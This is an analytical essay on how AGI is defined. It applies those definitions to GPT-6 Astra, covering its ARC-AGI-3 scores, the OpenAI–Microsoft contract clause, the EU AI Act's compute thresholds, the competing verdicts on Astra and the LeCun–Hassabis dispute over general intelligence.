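| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but a large difference with the standard harness. Even at maximum effort, Astra scored 34 points lower with the standard harness than it did with the adapter and no reasoning effort. More reasoning on each move was expensive and only partly made up for not remembering earlier moves.

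Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with hidden reasoning switched off may reason in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. The bottom row also suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the adapter's only benefit. If the model had none to preserve, the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

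### Does outside memory count?

A sceptic could say the adapter supplied an ability Astra lacked. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, listed memory among the things the games would test. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

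But the adapter's memory is empty when a game begins, and everything it later holds about the game comes from what the model saw, did and concluded while playing. In Chollet's terms, the memory adds nothing to the priors, whereas a harness with a strategy written by an engineer adds a great deal. Whether outside help adds to the priors is a better test of its legitimacy than whether it sits inside the network. A person whose memory was wiped after every move would also do badly at these games, but it would be strange to conclude that the person could not learn them.

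ARC Prize tried harnesses of the more suspect kind before the launch. It hired researchers to develop them on three public games and then ran them on the rest. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score stayed at 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that such harnesses work on games their makers have seen and fail on others. The evidence is weaker than that, because neither game was among the three it names, and the harness failed on the public game that only two out of 14 people finished. The 97.1% score does show that Opus could perceive at least one game well enough to play it. How far this holds for other games is disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend mainly on perception, or how well a system turns a grid of numbers into objects and space, and much less on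 planning.

The experiments show that testers had been underestimating what these networks could learn within a single game, but not that memory is all that generality requires. GPT-5.6 with retained reasoning and compaction scored 38.3% on the easier games, while GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of help scored 99.9% on the harder ones. Most of that difference came from changes in the newer model, and OpenAI has not said how much was due to a larger network and how much to different training.

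They also leave open whether a system can retain what it learns. Astra used its notes on a game only for that game, and playing the games did not change its network. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably still count that as a gap, since their memory tests measure what a system retains for days or weeks. A person who had played fifty of these games would be better at the fifty-first, but the score does not measure this kind of improvement.

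### Practising for the test

A test of unfamiliar tasks becomes less useful as the tasks become familiar, and AI companies have strong reasons to prepare for a famous test. ARC Prize believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. A company can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and then train on the reasoning that succeeded. With enough repetition, the training covers so much of the range of possible puzzles that little in the real test is new. The model can then do well through practice on similar puzzles, even though the hidden ones stay secret.

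The best evidence that models have trained on ARC puzzles comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions didn't include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour scheme. Its training data must have included ARC puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

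Systems built only for these puzzles can also score well on them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that researchers trained on ARC data alone in about four hours. It solved 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) cites a recursive network a tenth of that size that scored about 45%. Nobody would call either network general. The same score is stronger evidence of generality when it comes from a model that also writes software and translates Portuguese, but the score alone does not distinguish that model from one trained only on the puzzles.

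ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because most of its games are private and deliberately differ from the public ones. But developers can generate practice games as well as practice puzzles, and ARC Prize can discount systems prepared for the test only if it knows how companies trained them. Specialised systems have done well on this test too. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs without an internet connection. ARC Prize's account of Astra includes nothing like Gemini's slip, and the notes Astra wrote during play look like real discovery. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording, for instance, which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten and in what order. But a model that had practised on a thousand similar games could also write good notes.

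### A full score and AGI

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It was also more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost around $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

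The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It later called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, though some people were doing so. It said it had made clear at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games are small and closed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal to find.

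ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas and should appear in early 2027. A new test need not mean that the foundation is moving the goalposts, because success at 135 games could not show that a system can learn any skill. A low score did count against a system, because one that can learn anything people can learn should be able to learn these games. A high score removes that objection, but it doesn't show that the system can learn skills nobody has tested. The foundation says the series measures the gap that remains between AI and people, so each version is useful only until a system passes it.

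## Definitions with legal force: OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and the EU AI Act

ARC Prize's refusal to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI had no financial consequences, but until April 2026 a verdict on AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars, because its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had built one. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties based on a judgement about generality, and the European Commission can fine companies that ignore them.

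### The Charter's definition

The Charter of OpenAI, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The Charter's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous." A system with expert-level skill that waits for instructions after every step could rank very high on Morris and colleagues' grid, but it would not be AGI under the Charter. The Charter doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough, or whether autonomy means what a system could do alone or what its owner lets it do. If autonomy depends on what the owner allows, a company could keep a system from being AGI by having a person approve each step.

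The Charter measures breadth by economic value. This is practical because wage statistics already list the work people pay for, and using them doesn't require a theory of the mind. But the measure leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and it doesn't require learning. A system that developers had trained separately for every job would qualify, although Chollet would give it little credit for intelligence.

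The Charter also doesn't exclude physical work, whereas Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues do. Paraphrases often omit such details. For example, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version drops autonomy and manual labour and lowers the standard from outperforming people to matching them.

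The Charter's threshold is "most", which could mean most jobs or most of the money paid for work. In an economy of 40 office workers who earn $100,000 a year each and 60 manual workers who earn $50,000 each, an AI that beats people at all the office work and none of the manual work covers 57% of the wages but only 40% of the jobs. If the AI then does the office work for a tenth of the old price, that work is worth $400,000 a year instead of $4 million. Its share of the total falls to about 12% if manual wages stay the same, which puts the AI far below "most" because it made the work cheaper. Fixing prices at a date before the AI arrived would solve this, but the Charter names no date.

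None of this mattered much in a statement of principles, but a commercial contract needs a more definite test. OpenAI makes only one promise in the Charter that depends on AGI. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building it first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and help it instead, with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

### What AGI meant in the contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. That July, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document uses the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word.

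Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so. Fortune reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable because the definition was vague and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI.

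A later agreement seems to have added a financial test. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the agreement itself. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people, so a profitable system would still have had to meet the older standard. The reports therefore don't support the conclusion, which many people drew, that the companies had redefined AGI as $100 billion in profit.

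Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that only designs drugs, or earn little from a very general one because competitors sell something similar for less. But the profit test made sense as protection for Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so it would have struggled to argue that it had passed it early.

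### From an expert panel to no test

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. They replaced those terms six months later. The table compares the two versions, based on the summaries in OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026). The detail on research after April comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

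| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or to 2030, whichever comes first | Winding down, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
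| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a cap |
| Where other developers can buy access to OpenAI's models | Mainly Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Any cloud service, though products normally reach Azure first |

The October version had already greatly reduced what Microsoft would lose from a declaration of AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended the payments and Microsoft's access to research methods. But the agreement defined those methods narrowly, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' design, their trained parameters and the code that runs them.

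It also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to keep its models below certain limits on computation, which were well above what the largest systems of the time had used. The companies presumably chose computation because a developer can count the operations used in training, and there was no way to measure how close a model was to AGI.

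Experts would need a definition of AGI to verify that it had been reached, even if their verification seems better than a declaration by an interested party. The Decoder complained that the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no list of panel members. In February 2026, a joint statement on Microsoft's blog said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not give the definition.

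The April agreement removed the problem by dropping AGI from its terms. Microsoft states that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The Irish Times reports the same and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty to announce AGI. The day before the companies announced the change, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

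These terms still applied in late October 2026, when Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that Microsoft had received $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to the end of September. Microsoft did not separate the revenue share from payments for cloud services in that figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declared an "AGI era" in September, as Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* records, but by then no payment depended on the declaration.

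### "Significant generality" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of AGI. Open Future (2025) reproduces the definition in Article 3(63), which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also requires that other developers can build the model into a variety of products. It applies regardless of how the company sells the model, but excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

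The AI Act's definition requires some skill as well as breadth, since the model must perform tasks "competently". It doesn't compare the model with people, and it requires neither autonomy nor economic value. The standard is low enough that the models behind ordinary chatbots meet it. This suits the Act's purpose, because the duties it places on providers would achieve little if they applied only to machines that outperformed most workers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

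The Act does not define "significant generality", but Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, offers a guide. It treats models as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that use training compute, the total number of calculations in training, as their main indicator. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the reason: compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition) and it can generate language,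 or images or video from text. An earlier draft suggested 10²² operations, a tenth as many, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick.

A common rule of thumb shows how the figure relates to size:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. By this rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts looked at eight real models, and PPC Land gives figures for two of them:

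| | Parameters | Training | Compute | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| Model H | 1 billion | 370,000 hours of chip time | 6.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

Both models have enough parameters for the recital, but only the smaller one passes the compute threshold. However, the estimates may not be comparable. The figure for Model A matches the rule of thumb exactly, while the figure for Model H would imply training on more than 100 trillion tokens, a huge amount for such a small model. Compute is easier to estimate than generality, but a model near the threshold could fall above or below it depending on how its compute is estimated.

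### Large models that are still narrow

The European Commission says the criterion is "not an absolute rule", so a model above the threshold may lack significant generality, and one below it may have it. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a defined task that would probably put a model outside the rules.

A weather model normally fails the criterion because it produces forecasts rather than language or pictures. A model that only transcribes speech is a harder case. It generates text, and a company could easily use more than 10²³ operations to train it, so it could meet both parts of the criterion. But it does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so it falls outside the Act's definition, which takes precedence over the compute threshold in the guidelines.

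The guidelines are not legally binding either. They describe how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters more now than in 2025 because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

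The Act's second compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, concerns a model's level of capability rather than its breadth. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and may therefore pose "systemic risk". Its provider has extra duties, including testing the model for safety and protecting it from theft, but can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. The EU therefore treats breadth and level as separate questions but uses compute as a first indication of both.

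This is a sensible way to sort models, but it isn't evidence that scale causes generality. Companies that use 10²³ operations to train a language model usually train it on text about almost everything, so large language models tend to be broad. The breadth could come from the variety of the data, the size of the model or both. Computation alone is not enough, because a large model trained only on weather records is still narrow.

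### One model under both definitions

The imagined expert that stops after every step is a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act but not AGI under OpenAI's Charter. A system that is mediocre at many tasks could also be general-purpose, depending on how strictly a court read "competently", but it would not be AGI because it would not outperform people at much paid work. A chess program meets neither definition, however much computation went into it.

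The definitions also give companies opposite incentives. A finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, while a company selling a model in Europe avoids the duties of a general-purpose provider if the model is found to be narrow. Outsiders can check a count of operations much more easily than a claim to outperform humans at most work.

Finally, the Charter's definition applies to systems, while the Act's applies to models. Suppose a developer gives an existing model a new harness that lets it plan and finish a month's work alone. The system might now be autonomous enough to meet the Charter's definition when it wasn't before, but the model would be no more general under the Act.

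## One system, several verdicts: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after AGI was dropped from its contract with Microsoft. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Astra can work inside ordinary software. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a demonstration video showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while booking a tennis court.

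Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he thought the company was "there" but left readers to decide. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra or the next one.

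Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived," adding that 400,000 more chips would come online next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and also sells it chips, while OpenAI's official account never used the term. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. But he had already announced AGI once that year, as Kahn (2026) reported in March in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* TechSpot notes that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw that time. The September announcement would need a different standard, since AGI can't arrive twice by the same one, but Huang didn't give any.

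### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers had proposed since 1950. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a required level of evidence. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. This wording differs from the Charter's and would be no easier to test.

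The Society lists a wide range of tests and measures. In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a machine has to converse like a person. In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The Coffee Test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs people do for pay. The list also includes Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, *Levels of AGI*, Atari games, the length of task an AI can finish alone, and the crash rates of driverless cars. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a chatbot that passed Turing's test would fail the Coffee Test because it has no body. The Society concludes that researchers have never generally accepted any empirical test for AGI.

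Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Scores are lower on three tests of AI agents, at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. This unevenness is hard to interpret because completing 41.4% of a set of tasks doesn't show whether a typical person would complete more or fewer. ARC-AGI-3 is more useful here because people played the same games.

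The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. The evidence for the Imitation Game, Turing's test, is strong. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that people in a March 2025 experiment judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Astra could probably do as well with suitable instructions, but that is a guess based on a different model's results. Other abilities on the list were not tested directly on Astra, and a model that works through a computer can't attempt the Coffee Test without a robot.

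### Credit for another model's work

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a formal language and verified it. Many people would take finding such a proof as better evidence of AGI than any benchmark, but it would be evidence about the internal model, not Astra.

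The AGI Society therefore declines to credit Astra with the discovery, and it is clearly right, because generality is a property of a single system. If achievements could be pooled, a chess program, a translation program and AlphaFold would together look fairly general, even though none of them can do what the others do. Pooling is especially misleading when the other model is stronger, since its best results are the ones Astra is least likely to match. Testers could fairly have judged the two models together if OpenAI had sold them as one product, but Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra.

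Astra does deserve credit for formalising the proof, which is close to one of the tasks in a well-known bet about AGI.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 and expects fast progress. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as pushing the limits of the most capable people, apparently in this order:

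| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
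| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

Ten completely separate systems would not count. The bet allows some tailoring for each task, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. None of the tasks are physical, partly because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

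Marcus first said that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but that no AI he knew of had yet done any of the ten tasks, according to a copy of his comments in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He was more critical after Huang's post. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions", and that Astra met only one or two of the ten. The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the video game task, though they are much simpler than most commercial games. The Navier–Stokes work is relevant to the last task, but the test suggested in the clarified terms requires an AI to succeed on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics.

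Marcus is right that Huang offered no definition, but the ten tasks are a poor reason to deny that Astra is general. A system that completes all six tasks in the first two rows still needs two from the bottom row to reach eight, so someone who could do everything expected of an ordinary adult, a good lawyer and a good programmer would fail. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but that doesn't make fewer successes evidence against it. A failure in the first row would be a better objection, because Astra would have a real gap in its breadth if it couldn't follow the plot of an ordinary film.

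Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly complains that several of the tasks need superintelligence. It adds that Marcus had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the versatility of a well-educated adult.

### AGI, but barely

The consultancy Forrester accepted the claim that Astra is AGI. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It thinks Astra clearly meets the tool-building criterion and only just meets the learning one, although what the model learns in a session is lost when the session ends. It rates collaboration the weakest of the three.

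The evidence for tool-building is good. ARC Prize ran Astra in a separate harness that let it execute code, and Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Forrester's verdict is less convincing. Forrester itself says Astra is barely over the threshold on two of the three criteria. Its first stage of AGI also requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires autonomy across domains.

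Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI", a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, corresponds to Morris and colleagues' Competent level. Legg has long put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at about 50%. That forecast predates Astra, so it doesn't show whether he thinks Astra qualifies.

### The argument that AGI came earlier

Other people thought the announcements were late. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their argument, which starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that humans have it, and set aside the view that nobody does.

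Chen and colleagues rely on accumulated evidence rather than a single test. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence this way, from what they say and do. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no one achieves. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we require of a person.

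Much of their case rejects proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a general intelligence need not be perfect, know everything, think as humans do or surpass them. It also need not be fast, efficient or profitable. Making things up doesn't disqualify it either, they say, because people have false memories and assert them confidently. Most of this is easy to accept, since nobody would deny a person general intelligence for being slow or bad at chemistry. Their rejection of three other requirements is more contentious.

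**Autonomy.** Chen and colleagues concede that language models act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that *general* intelligence may well require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle shows only that something can be intelligent without doing that.

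This is a strong reply because it connects autonomy with breadth. A system that can't choose goals can't do work that consists partly of choosing them, such as running a business. But the reply is weaker against Astra than it was against February's models. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had to work out what to aim for without instructions, and it did. Somebody still had to launch the games, but it's less obvious why that should make Astra narrow.

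Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is biased towards humans. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do and then objected to a human standard. They could resolve this by ruling that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do, but then the verdict depends on who chooses the tasks.

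**Efficient learning.** A child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but on Chollet's definition the player who took a year is more intelligent. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned much better. More results from Astra won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "intelligence" means.

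Like Ned Block, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects behaviour as a test of machine intelligence, arguing that a lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says we also know that they have human brains and no hidden phone to consult. Similarly, shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would have to look harder if they knew the shop was full of convincing fakes.

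Maudlin's argument is a good reason to distrust exam results, because a model may have seen very similar questions. The argument is weaker when the tasks are new and secret. A table can't contain the answers to a game that the table's makers have never seen, so Astra's success on the private games is better evidence than the olympiad medals. That success would not persuade Maudlin, who says that no output, however good, would be enough by itself.

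The people who have used the term longest are also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI. He explained to Musser that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint isn't really about generality, because a machine could be as general as Goertzel without exceeding his abilities.

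### Verdicts by definition

The EU's definition is the easiest for Astra to meet. If each of 100,000 chips performed a thousand trillion useful operations a second, training would pass 10²³ operations, the threshold for general-purpose models, in about 17 minutes, and 10²⁵, the threshold for systemic risk, in about 28 hours. The table applies each definition as written. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have taken the measurement the definition requires, even where the likely result is fairly clear.

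| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Untested | Covers nearly every industrial and military job |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Untested | Astra can learn unfamiliar games, but the definition also asks for self-understanding and self-control, and sets no test for either |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Untested | No program can compute the exact score, and there is no pass mark |
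| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' generality | Untested | Needs success rates at each level of difficulty, and has no pass mark |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | Met | The chatbots of 2023 had already reached this level |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent | Untested | Requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, without listing the tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, grade 3 of 5 | Met | ChatGPT-3.5 already had this grade; grades 4 and 5 are untested |
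| Gottfredson's statement | Untested | Names abilities but no tasks or required level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 points | Untested, probably not met | No published total; the model doesn't retain what it learns unless software saves it |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Untested | Needs comparison with a representative sample of adults |
| Chollet's formula | Untested | Needs details of the training that OpenAI has not disclosed, and has no pass mark |
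| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Untested | Astra matched people on the games, which are a small sample of human skills |
| OpenAI's Charter | Untested, probably not met | Requires outperforming people at most paid work, and doesn't exclude manual jobs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Met | Performs a wide range of tasks, and its training was far above the compute threshold |
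| Marcus and Brundage, eight tasks of ten | Not met | One or two, by Marcus's count |
| Forrester, "competent" AGI | Met, by Forrester's own scoring | Builds tools and learns within a session |
| Chen and colleagues | Met | They judged that earlier models already qualified |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Untested | Corresponds to Morris and colleagues' Competent level, which is also untested |

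## Are humans general? The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Most definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra use humans as the standard, which assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argues that the phrase means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that people feel general only because they can't see what they are unable to do.

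LeCun had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a Paris talk in February 2025, where he said his group at Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On the podcast, he used chess as an example. If a player has 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. Computers do this easily, but LeCun said people "suck" at it because they don't have the memory to search so many branches.

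Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense covers every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Human brains and large AI models, he said, both come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

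Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about the concept of general intelligence, but neither was defending the AI of the day. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos a month later, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both he and LeCun doubted large language models would lead there.

### Unlimited time and finite brains

LeCun and three colleagues gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete. They add that it wouldn't matter if it were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

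Counting the possible rules shows how tiny this fraction is. Suppose a rule turns *n* yes-or-no inputs, such as which lights on a panel are lit, into a single yes or no. The inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, and a rule can give either answer for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules.

| Inputs | Combinations of inputs | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 10³⁰⁸ |
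| 50 | About 1.1 million billion | 2 to the power of that number |

Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so knowing one requires storing its answer for every combination of inputs. With 50 inputs, that would take about 140 terabytes. In his own version of the argument, which is about vision, LeCun supposes a million inputs.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine. A brain, a chess program and a data centre can each handle only a near-zero share of the possible rules, so we can't use the count to judge which is the most general. The count does show that humans lack universal intelligence, but Hassabis never claimed they had it. Most of the rules that people miss are lists of random answers that nobody would have any reason to learn.

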